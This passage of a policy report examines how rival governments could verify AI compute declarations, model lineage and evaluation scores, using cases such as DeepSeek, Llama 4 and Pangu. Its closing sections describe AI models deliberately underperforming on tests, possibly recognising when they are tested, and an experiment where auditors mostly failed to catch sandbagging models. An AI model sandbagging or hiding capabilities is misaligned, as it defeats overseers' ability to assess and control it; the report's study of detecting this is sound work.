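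Even so, the 20,000 stronger chips alone could supply 175 million chip-hours in a year, 63 times what DeepSeek declared for V3. Nobody outside the company knows how much of that time went into research that made V3 possible. If a government truthfully declared only its final run, its rivals could still badly misjudge its capacity. A compute declaration should therefore list final runs, failed runs and research separately, and state whether the developer trained on another model's outputs.

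### Checking the run

Outsiders can test whether the V3 figures fit together. Training a language model takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Two of the six are the multiplication and addition needed to make a prediction, and the other four go into working out how to correct the parameter. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. So the training took about

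6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

or 3.3 trillion trillion. Spread over 2.788 million chip-hours, this is about 327 trillion operations per second for each chip. An H800 can do at most about 989 trillion a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so the chips ran at about a third of that peak. Large training runs commonly manage 30% to 45%. DeepSeek did much of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, which has twice the peak speed, so it did not need exceptional efficiency to reach this figure.

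*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) reaches a similar result with general formulas for training costs. A rule of thumb for the best amount of training data gives 13.4 trillion tokens for a model of V3's size, and the formulas predict 2.9 trillion trillion FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours. The predicted cost is only $2.9 million, mainly because the paper uses a lower price for computation than DeepSeek did.

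*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3's chip-hours with the 30.84 million that Meta needed for Llama 3.1 405B, a model with similar or worse performance. Meta's total is 11 times as high, which also made V3's look suspiciously low, but the difference in design accounts for almost the whole gap. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, which is also 11 times as many as V3 uses, and both companies trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens.

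This check can expose a tenfold understatement of the hours, but probably not a twofold one. If DeepSeek had declared a tenth of the hours, its chips would have had to run well above their maximum speed even in 8-bit arithmetic, which is impossible. If it had declared half, they would have had to run at a third of their peak 8-bit speed, which is ambitious but possible.

It also relies on DeepSeek's own figure for the amount of training data, which outsiders cannot determine from the finished model. A developer that understated its tokens and chip-hours by the same proportion would pass, unless inspectors also had its training logs and checkpoints.

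### The $294,000 for R1

R1 is a version of V3 that DeepSeek trained further to reason at length before answering. The first R1 paper, published in January 2025, gave no figure for the computation this training used. Patel and colleagues called the omission deliberate and argued that a figure would have shown that DeepSeek had more chips than its public image suggested.

DeepSeek published a training cost for R1 in September 2025, in material accompanying its *Nature* paper on the model. The company used 512 H800 chips for 198 hours to train R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner, and for about 80 hours to train R1. Preparing example answers took another 5,000 chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the total comes to $294,000.

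| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3, all declared stages | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Example answers for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

The $294,000 excludes the cost of V3, the model on which R1 was built, which was 19 times as much. It also excludes preparatory experiments on smaller models, for which DeepSeek said it had used A100s, an older Nvidia chip. Like the V3 figure, it does not cover staff or hardware. By coincidence, the two declared costs add up to slightly less than $6 million, which matches the "under $6 million" that Quartz gave for R1.

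If the figure of 512 chips is right, SemiAnalysis was wrong about why DeepSeek had withheld it. DeepSeek had already disclosed a cluster four times that size for V3, so publishing the figure would not have revealed a hidden stock of chips. Companies leave things out of papers for many reasons, so an omission is weak evidence of concealment.

The R1 figure is harder to check than the V3 figure. DeepSeek trained R1 mostly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and learns from how well it does. The computation required depends on the number and length of the attempts, which an outsider cannot work out from the finished model. Reinforcement learning took about 5% of the declared chip-hours for V3 and R1 together. If that share grows, inspectors will be able to learn less about a model's training computation from its size and the amount of text it was trained on.

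### An accusation with no stated source

The US bars the export to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper. In December 2025 The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* reported that DeepSeek was using several thousand Blackwell chips. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), the chips went first to data centres in countries where Nvidia could legally sell them, and after they passed an inspection there, smugglers dismantled the equipment and shipped it to China. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports* notes that the story relied on six unnamed sources. Nvidia replied that it had seen no evidence of such smuggling.

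On 23 February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The official said that the chips were probably at DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia, in northern China, and that the US believed DeepSeek would remove technical indicators of their use. The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. According to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), Nvidia declined to comment and DeepSeek did not respond. The Chinese embassy in Washington neither confirmed nor denied the claim, but said that Beijing opposed "expansive use of export controls" and politicising trade and technology.

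Other governments had little evidence for judging the claim. The official had named a company, a type of chip and a region, which is more specific than many intelligence leaks, but had also given an explanation for any future lack of evidence. If analysts had examined the model and found no trace of Blackwells, the official's supporters could have said that DeepSeek had removed it. An innocent company would therefore have had trouble clearing itself.

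The timing of the accusation also gave people reason to suspect its motive. Policymakers in Washington were debating whether to let Chinese companies buy the H200, a less advanced Nvidia chip. David Sacks, the White House's chief adviser on AI, argued that selling advanced chips to China would discourage Chinese firms from catching up with Nvidia. Former officials who opposed such sales cited the accusation as a reason not to allow them. The accusation may still be true, but a government would need better evidence before accusing a treaty partner.

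### What DeepSeek disclosed about V4

The model came out in late April 2026 as V4, in a large version called Pro and a smaller one called Flash. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, gives enough detail to estimate the training computation. Pro uses 49 billion parameters for each token and trained on 33 trillion tokens, so it took about 9.7 trillion trillion FLOP, three times as much as V3. Flash took about 2.5 trillion trillion. But the report's abstract and its description of the training set-up give neither chip-hours nor a cost, whereas the abstract of V3's report gave the chip-hours.

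DeepSeek mentioned hardware in one place, where it reported testing a technique for overlapping computation and communication on both Nvidia chips and Huawei's Ascend chips. It found that the technique sped up inference (running a finished model), but this does not show which chips trained V4.

Others drew larger conclusions about Chinese self-sufficiency. EHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break from Nvidia* (2026), on the website of DeepSeek's home city, presented the release as a step away from American hardware. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek launches 1.6 trillion parameter V4 on Huawei chips* reported that DeepSeek had trained V4 on Ascend chips and so avoided the Nvidia supply chain "entirely". Huawei claimed only that its chips had done part of the training of Flash. According to the Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*,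 DeepSeek did not specify whether it had also used Nvidia chips.

### The fingerprint in the weights

Unemployment Labs published technical evidence on 12 November 2026 in *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. Before training begins, a developer fills a model with random numbers, and the pattern of those numbers depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has. Training changes the numbers but leaves faint traces of the original values. Will DePue of Unemployment Labs recovered these traces from published models and searched for the chip and starting settings that would reproduce them.

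V3 matched Hopper, as DeepSeek had declared. V4-Flash matched a type of Blackwell with 148 cores, and V4-Pro a type with 152. The method gave the right answer for each of 24 models whose developers had named their hardware. The search covered about 6 trillion combinations, so the best match by luck should have been about 8 standard deviations above the average. For each model that matched Blackwell, the strongest match was at least 49 standard deviations above it. The latest readable models from Alibaba, Tencent and several other Chinese companies still matched Hopper.

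This is strong evidence that DeepSeek created V4's starting weights on Blackwells. It is weaker evidence that DeepSeek trained the model on them, because a developer could start a model on one chip and train it on others. Huawei's statement about Flash could also be true, since Huawei claimed only part of the work. But a developer with access to Blackwells would have little reason to use them only for the first few minutes.

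The legal question depends on where the chips were, which the analysis does not show. Until late 2026, a Chinese company could often rent Blackwells in another country without breaking American rules. *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (China Money Network, 2026) quoted an investor who described chips in Malaysia that were "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in". *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in June that officials were worried about another route, purchases through overseas subsidiaries.

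| The official's claim in February 2026 | Public evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek trained the model on Blackwells | Probably true |
| The chips were in Inner Mongolia | None either way |
| DeepSeek would remove the signs | It left at least one |
| DeepSeek may have broken export controls | Unresolved |

According to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, the US government also accused another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, of buying Blackwell systems and renting time on foreign ones. This accusation fits the technical evidence too, since DePue found the Blackwell pattern in Moonshot's Kimi K3. The partial support for both accusations is a reason to take the next one more seriously, but outsiders still cannot tell how good the intelligence behind them was.

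In North Korea, the IAEA could compare American satellite photographs with its own plutonium samples. Nobody could make a similar check on DeepSeek until nearly nine months after the accusation, and it was possible only because DeepSeek publishes its weights. If V4 had been a closed model, other countries would still have only an unnamed official's word and DeepSeek's silence to go on. An AI agreement could let inspectors examine a model's weights and its starting settings when one party makes a specific accusation. The accuser could then keep its source secret, because inspectors would rely on their own findings. However, developers who know about DePue's method can avoid leaving this particular trace, so inspectors should not count on finding it in future models.

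### Counting chips across borders

Analysts can also detect smuggling by comparing the number of chips manufacturers have shipped with the number in known data centres or out of use. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) report in *No Red Flags* that SemiAnalysis has consistently found more AI chips leaving factories than data centres outside China account for. They estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At about 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that would be about 750,000 chips.

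Their public evidence comes from trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times more servers from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports sending to China. Most of that gap arises because, when a server travels from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China, Taiwan records a sale to Malaysia, while China records the country where the server was made. The category also includes ordinary servers that anyone may export. But the prices suggest AI chips, since servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than ordinary servers. Nanos and colleagues put the value of this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. These figures are a good reason to suspect large-scale smuggling, but they don't show whether any of the chips went to DeepSeek.

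Such accounts are also too coarse to find a single training run. DePue's best estimate is that V4-Pro needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells for two to three months, though the number could be anywhere from 750 to 6,000. Suppose, for illustration, that the world has 10 million advanced chips. Even if analysts could account for them to within 1%, which would be impressive, the margin of error would be 100,000 chips, enough for 40 clusters of 2,500. An inventory also goes out of date as soon as someone moves a chip, as The Information reported that the smugglers did after the inspection. Some proposals would deal with this by having the chips confirm their own location.

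Remote access creates a different problem, because a foreign company can use chips that are where the records place them. The Wall Street Journal, as cited by Unemployment Labs, reported that about 36,000 Blackwells were going into data centres in Malaysia for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. American rules used to depend mainly on where the chips were going. According to *Trump Admin Moves to Strangle China's Remote Access to American AI Chips* (Wright, 2026), the Commerce Department announced new rules in November 2026 that also depend on who uses the chips. The new rules are meant to stop companies headquartered in "countries of concern" from training advanced models on American chips abroad.

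A compute cap would need a rule from the start on whether to count chips by location or by user. Counting by location would put those 36,000 chips in Malaysia's total, and counting by user would put them in China's. Without an agreed rule, Malaysia could leave them out because a Chinese company uses them, and China could do the same because they are in Malaysia.

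## Model registration and models that were not what their makers said

Will DePue could trace DeepSeek's V4 to Blackwell chips because DeepSeek had published the model's weights. A register would also cover models whose weights stay secret, and for those, other countries would have to rely on what the developer entered. Companies have already advertised one model's score while releasing another, and have faced accusations of building a "new" model out of a competitor's.

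### What a register would hold

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposed that governments keep national registers of the most capable models. Before deploying a model, its developer would report its size, the computation used to train it, the amount and source of its training data, the hardware, and the results of any tests. The developer would confirm or update the entry twice a year. Customers would have to check that a model was registered before using it, and this would be the main pressure on developers to register. It would not affect a model the developer kept for itself.

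Rival governments would also want the registration to include the model's lineage, meaning any earlier models the developer built it from, and a cryptographic hash of its weights, the same kind of code that could protect training records from later changes. Without the lineage, a developer could declare only the computation it added to someone else's model, and the new model would appear to have taken much less computation than it did.

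If a party registers a hash of a model's weights in March and shows inspectors a model in September, the inspectors can calculate the hash of the second model and check whether it is identical to the first, because there is no known practical way to make a different file with the same hash. The hash does not reveal the weights, so a party could safely give it to a rival.

Any change to a model's file, even a harmless one, changes its hash, so the file no longer matches the registered entry. Developers often round a model's weights to fewer bits to reduce the cost of running it, and saving the same weights in another file format also changes the hash. An inspector who finds a mismatch therefore cannot tell a rounded copy from a different model. Developers could get around this by also registering the rounded copy and the exact conversion procedure, so that inspectors could repeat the conversion.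 Each fine-tuned update would need its own entry. A hash also cannot show which model a server is running, which would take evidence from the chips, and it gives no information about unregistered models.

### The European Union's notification rule

The EU already requires something close to registration. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP (10 trillion trillion operations). According to the European Commission's online edition of *Article 52*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The notice includes the estimated computation and the method used to calculate it, PPC Land reported. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. If the Commission learns of a model it wasn't notified about, it can designate the model as posing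 a systemic risk.

A developer may have to give notice of a model before training ends, when there are no final weights to hash. A register that used hashes would therefore need at least two filings, one for the planned run and one for the finished model.

Developers have had to notify the Commission since August 2025, but it could not enforce the rule until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, get access to a model for testing, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

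The threshold dates from 2023. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass it within months. The threshold can also miss efficient models. DeepSeek's V4-Pro used about 9.7 trillion trillion FLOP in its main training, 3% below the threshold. The Act counts cumulative computation, so later fine-tuning might have pushed V4-Pro over it.

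The EU treats lineage more loosely. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For a model at the threshold, a third is 3.3 trillion trillion FLOP, about as much as DeepSeek used to train V3. The rule spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but a treaty register that copied it would leave out some heavily modified models.

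### China's filing system

Chinese companies must file generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. An application that only calls a model already on file goes through a simpler registration with the local authorities. By 31 October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 services and registered 955 applications, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), the regulator's regular notice of new filings. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the totals at the end of 2025 as 748 and 435.

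Applications must also display the name and filing number of the model they use. China therefore has a partial public record of which products use which models, a simple form of lineage. But the duty to file depends on what a service could do to public opinion, not on how much computation went into the model, so a powerful model that a company used only for its own research would not need a filing. Both the EU and China collect this information for their own regulators, and neither has to convince a rival government that it is true.

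### Llama 4 on the leaderboard

On 5 April 2025 Meta released the first models in its Llama 4 family. It advertised a score that placed one of them, Maverick, second on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. In its announcement, Meta attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", which was different from the version people could download.

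Outside researchers noticed within about a day that the leaderboard version of Llama 4 differed from the released one, partly because it wrote much longer answers and used many emojis. Within three days the leaderboard's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. They then tested the released version, which came 32nd. Meta had disclosed the substitution, though not prominently. It denied a separate accusation that it had trained Llama 4 on test questions.

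In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who had recently left Meta as its chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that Llama 4's benchmark results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun did not run the Llama 4 team and was starting his own company. His account still carries some weight because he was a senior insider and it matches what outsiders had already found about the leaderboard.

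*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested as many as 27 variants on the leaderboard in a single month before the release. The leaderboard's operators let some companies test variants privately and publish only the score they liked best. Even if all 27 variants had been equally good, their scores would have differed by chance. If each score had a typical random error of 10 points, the highest of the 27 would on average be about 20 points too high. Singh and colleagues also warned that the version on the leaderboard may differ from the one available to the public.

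Most of them worked for Cohere, a competitor of Meta, and they disclosed that some of them had submitted models to the leaderboard. The operators denied that the leaderboard was unfair, saying that any company could submit more models. That reply addresses favouritism, but not the statistical problem of publishing only the best result.

If a register tied each score to a particular hash and developers had to register every variant before testing it, readers could see that the advertised score belonged to a different file from the released model, and that this score was the best of 27. The leaderboard's operators would also need to know that the model answering voters' questions had that hash.

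### Huawei's Pangu and a test of origin

On 30 June 2025 the Chinese technology company Huawei published the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter model that it said it had trained on its own Ascend chips. If Huawei had started from someone else's model, it would have overstated what Ascend chips and its own researchers could do.

A group calling itself HonestAGI made that accusation on 4 July. Its paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), argued that Huawei had derived Pangu from Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The group thought Huawei had used "upcycling", in which a developer copies parts of a finished model into a larger one and trains it further.

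Yoon and colleagues' test uses the four attention matrices in each layer of a model, which are tables of weights that help determine how much each word affects the processing of others. They calculated the standard deviation of the numbers in each matrix, which measures how widely the numbers spread around their average. Plotting the standard deviations for one type of matrix, layer by layer, gives a curve. To compare two models, they rescaled the curves so that only the shapes mattered, stretched the shorter curve if the models had different numbers of layers, and calculated the correlation. Identical shapes score 1 and unrelated shapes score about 0.

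| Models compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B, average | 0.927 |
| Pairs within the Qwen family | 0.4–0.9 |
| Most pairs among 12 models | 0.3–0.7 |

The test also gave the expected answer for several models with a known parent. For example, Nvidia's fine-tuned version of a Llama model kept almost exactly the same curves as the original, and an upcycled Qwen model remained very similar to the smaller model it came from.

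Huawei's research division, Noah's Ark Lab, denied the accusation on 5 July, saying that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). Zhang (2025) reported that the accuser had also pointed to a Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's published code. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that Huawei acknowledged using other companies' open-source code under the relevant standards. This reasonably explains the notice, because developers can share code without sharing weights, but it does not explain the correlation.

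Huawei issued a denial within a day, but this did not settle the matter. A correlation of 0.927 is suspicious, though only a little above the highest figure within the Qwen family. Yoon and colleagues called a coincidence extremely unlikely, but estimating the probability properly would require testing many pairs of models known to be independent, and their largest comparison covered only 12 models. HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub, although The Decoder noted that an archived copy survived.

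### South Korea's contest for home-grown models

South Korea's government is paying companies to develop "sovereign" models that do not depend on foreign ones. Five teams entered its contest, and the plan was to choose two winners at the end of 2026. The science ministry said fine-tuning a foreign model did not count as developing a domestic one, so an entrant that had built on a foreign model had a strong reason to hide it.

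On 1 January 2026, two days after the AI startup Upstage presented its model Solar Open, Seok-hyun Ko, the head of a rival AI startup, claimed that Solar Open was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. His evidence was a 96.8% similarity between some of the two models' LayerNorm parameters, which adjust the scale of the numbers passing through a model. Upstage held a public session the next day and showed Solar Open's training record, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. Ko later apologised, Digital Today reported.

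LayerNorm parameters are a poor test of origin because developers usually start them all at 1, and they often stay fairly close together. A common way to compare two lists of numbers is cosine similarity, which is 100% if one list is an exact multiple of the other. For two unrelated lists with the same average m and the same standard deviation s, it is about

1 ÷ (1 + (s ÷ m)²).

If the numbers in each list typically vary by 18% around their average, the similarity comes to 96.9%, almost exactly the figure Ko reported, even though neither list was copied from the other. The 18% is an illustration, not a measurement of these models. Yoon and colleagues avoided part of this problem by subtracting the average before comparing. They also preferred not to use LayerNorm parameters, because these are easy to alter.

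Ko also found that the two models' token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, had almost the same distribution. But he acknowledged that nearly identical designs and training code would produce this similarity, The Asia Business Daily reported. Statistical tests can therefore give similar results for models that share weights and models that share only a design and training code. This is a serious weakness because many developers copy published designs.

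Naver Cloud's case was different because its entry did contain a foreign component. AJP's *Naver's sovereign AI plan questioned over use of China's open-source technology* reported on 8 January that the entry used an encoder from Alibaba's Qwen to turn images into numbers the main model could process. On 15 January the ministry removed Naver from the contest for failing its "sovereignty" requirement, citing the encoder's weights, according to Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026). The models had first been presented 16 days earlier.

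SemiAnalysis defended Naver because the image and sound encoders were separate from the main language model and the government had at first been unclear about which open-source parts it allowed. Naver's score would otherwise have been good enough to advance. The main disagreement was therefore over the rule, much as the naval powers had to decide whether fuel counted towards a ship's weight. A register would have to specify, before developers started building, whether lineage covers every component or only the main model.

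### How much a match proves

Even a fairly accurate test of origin would produce many false alarms if officials used it on every new model they registered. Suppose 1% of unrelated pairs look like a match, and an official compares a new model with 1,245 others, the number of services on file in China. The official should expect about 12 false matches for that one model. The same problem arises when an accuser compares many models and publishes only the closest pair, or when a company publishes only its best leaderboard score.

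A match is therefore better treated as a reason to ask for training records than as proof. The records should show whether the developer started from scratch. A model with random weights does no better than guessing, so its initial error, on the usual scale, is about the natural logarithm of the number of tokens it can choose from. For 150,000 tokens, that is about 11.9. A trained language model usually has an error nearer 2, and a model built from it would normally start well below 11.9. A dishonest developer could fake these records, but inspectors could test them by rerunning the training between two early checkpoints.

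Finding no match does not prove that a model is independent either. A developer can train a model on another model's answers without copying its weights, as DeepSeek did when it used outputs from its R1 series to train V3. Comparing weights would not reveal this. DePue's method might help detect copied weights, since a model built from Qwen should keep traces of Qwen's original random numbers, but not copied answers.

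### A substitute, a false lineage and an omission

A party that registers one model and uses another might be trying to exaggerate or hide its ability. Meta's leaderboard version made Llama 4 look better than the released model was. A government hiding its ability would instead show inspectors a weaker model than the one its agencies used. In both cases inspectors can check the model in use against the registered hash, if they can get access to that model.

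Inspectors need information about a model's weights to check for a false lineage, but they may not need the weights themselves. The test used on Pangu needs only four numbers per layer, or 200 for a model with 50 layers. A developer could calculate these in front of inspectors, from a file whose hash matched the register, and keep the weights secret. The numbers would be enough to raise a suspicion, which the developer could then answer with training records, as Upstage did.

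If a developer leaves a model off a register, inspectors have no entry to examine. Outsiders can still find some omissions when the models are public. The EU requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and in August 2026 the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* listed 20 models that the lab thought should have had a summary but did not. The lab's researchers could compile the list because they knew the models existed.

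They could not have done the same for models that companies use only internally. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that the EU's rules exempt such models. Even if the rules do apply, the Commission can designate an undeclared model only after learning about it. It has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026), and a panel of independent experts can also alert it. Inspectors working for a rival government would have to look for signs of the training, starting with the chips and electricity it used.

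## Sharing evaluation results that may be inflated or depressed

A register can tie a test score to a particular file, which would stop a party from advertising one model's score and releasing a different one, as Meta did with Llama 4. But the score may still be too high because the model has seen the questions before, or too low because the tester made little effort to bring out what it can do. Rivals who share evaluation results therefore need to know how each party got them.

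### One model, many true scores

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has scored both 99.9% and 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports the two scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The two runs used different software around the model. ARC Prize's standard set-up is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The set-up adapted for OpenAI's models also preserves their hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize also ran the model in both set-ups at six levels of reasoning effort.

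| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

A developer could therefore truthfully report a score as low as 17.5% or as high as 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI declared the era of artificial general intelligence based on the 99.9%, while ARC Prize published both results on launch day. A government that wanted its model to look harmless could just as truthfully report the 17.5%.

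The standard set-up is better for ranking models because every model is tested under the same conditions. The adapted set-up gives a closer estimate of what a model can do for someone using its developer's own tools, so it matters more if the agreement is about dangerous capabilities.

The number of attempts matters too. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent try, its chance of succeeding at least once in k tries is

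1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that succeeds in 20% of attempts has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. For a task such as breaking into a computer, the 89% figure is more relevant if an attacker can keep trying, and the 20% figure is more relevant if the first failure raises the alarm.

A useful declaration would give the model's hash, the tools and prompts, the effort setting, the number of attempts and who ran the test. Governments have some practice in settling such details. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government testing bodies, held its first joint exercise in November 2024, led by the United States, Britain and Singapore. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* calls it a "proof-of-concept". The second exercise, in February 2025, looked at whether results change with the language of the test, and compared AI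 graders with human ones (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025). The third covered AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, lists participants from eight countries and the European Commission, but none from the US or China.

The exercises are useful groundwork because a change of language or grader can alter a score without anyone cheating. But the participants were refining their methods together and had little reason to hide what a model could do.

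### Scores that are too high

A model can score well on a test because its training data contained the answers. Suppose a share L of the questions has leaked and the model gets all of those right, while it can solve a share a of the others. Its score will be

L + (1 − L) × a.

If 30% of the questions on a test leak into the training data, a model that could otherwise solve half the test will score 65%. The developer may not know about the leak, because training data includes so much text from the internet.

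The usual defence is to keep the questions secret. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the prize's organisers recognise top scores only on tasks they have not published. But when a tester sends questions to a model running on its developer's servers, the developer can record them, so a secret test is most reliable the first time anyone uses it.

Parties can also inflate their results by choosing which ones to report. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found an apparent example when it tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro in April 2026. On the tests DeepSeek selected for its own report, V4 was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's tests it was similar to GPT-5, which was eight months old. The table compares V4 with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the American models it roughly matched on the tests DeepSeek selected.

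| Test, as run by CAISI | V4-Pro | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 91% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 74% | 79% |
| PortBench (software, unpublished) | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles, unpublished) | 46% | 63% |

CAISI combined its results using a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. On its scale, every 200 points triples the odds that a model will solve a given task. Opus 4.6 scored 199 points above V4, so if V4 had an even chance of solving a task, Opus would solve it about 75% of the time. GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, scored 460 points above V4 and would solve the same task about 93% of the time.

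This is not evidence that DeepSeek falsified anything. CAISI reran GPQA Diamond and got the result DeepSeek had reported. Leaked questions need not explain the gap on the unpublished tests either, since DeepSeek may have chosen the subjects in which V4 was strongest. All the models scored at least 90% on the mathematics tests, so a better model could not have led by much. V4 also trailed Opus by 14 points on hacking challenges taken from an existing training platform, where any leaked answers should have helped it.

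### When the tester is a rival

CAISI's parent department had an interest in DeepSeek performing poorly. After CAISI tested three earlier DeepSeek models in 2025, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the findings as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI", MeriTalk reported. The marketing company Winsome Marketing objected on its blog that the tests CAISI had built for the evaluation were hard for others to verify. It also noted that CAISI had accused the models of repeating false Chinese government narratives without specifying which narratives it had tested. Both objections are reasonable, though a marketing blog has little authority on the subject.

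CAISI guarded against some of this in 2026. It chose its tests before it had the results, and ran V4 with the settings that DeepSeek recommends. But it used the same general-purpose software, from a testing toolkit called Inspect, for all the tests in which models act as agents, and it acknowledges that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers'. GPT-6 Astra's score differed by more than 37 points between set-ups, so a rival's choice of software could easily determine whether a country appears to be two months behind or eight.

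Keeping a test secret protects it from leaks but also prevents the other side from checking it. Two governments could get around this by each contributing half of the secret questions and publishing all of them afterwards. They would then need new questions for every test, and good ones are expensive to write.

### Scores that are too low

A tester can underestimate a model without meaning to. In July 2026 OpenAI was puzzled by the low scores of its model GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3. On one of the games, no leading model had got past the first level with the official set-up, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and condense long conversations. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI is arguing for a higher score for its own model, but ARC Prize's later results for GPT-6 Astra support the argument.

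The test may also be too easy. In June, METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates advanced models, gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model solved some that none of the public models METR had previously tested had solved, and METR could not use the tasks to set an upper limit on its abilities. A perfect score also sets no upper limit, so if two countries both report 100% on ARC-AGI-3, neither learns which is ahead.

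Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is harder to deal with. Under an agreement that restricts models above some level of capability, a developer would gain by keeping its model's score below that level. A model that could recognise tests might also sandbag without its developer intending it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that the company's models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

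### An experiment in catching underperformance

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues, most of them at UK AISI, tested whether outsiders could tell an underperforming model from an honest one. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately did badly on at least one test. A second team had to find those two without knowing how the first team had made the models. To win, it had to assign a sandbagging probability of at least 90% to each underperforming model and at most 50% to each honest one.

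In the first round, the detecting team had 160 person-hours. It could read the models' answers, try different prompts, and use probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The team classified one of the five models correctly. It accused all three honest models of underperforming and cleared one of the two underperforming models. The team was confident that the model it cleared was "the only model that should be deployed". Its one correct accusation was partly luck, because the team was most confident that the model was underperforming on a reasoning test where it was not.

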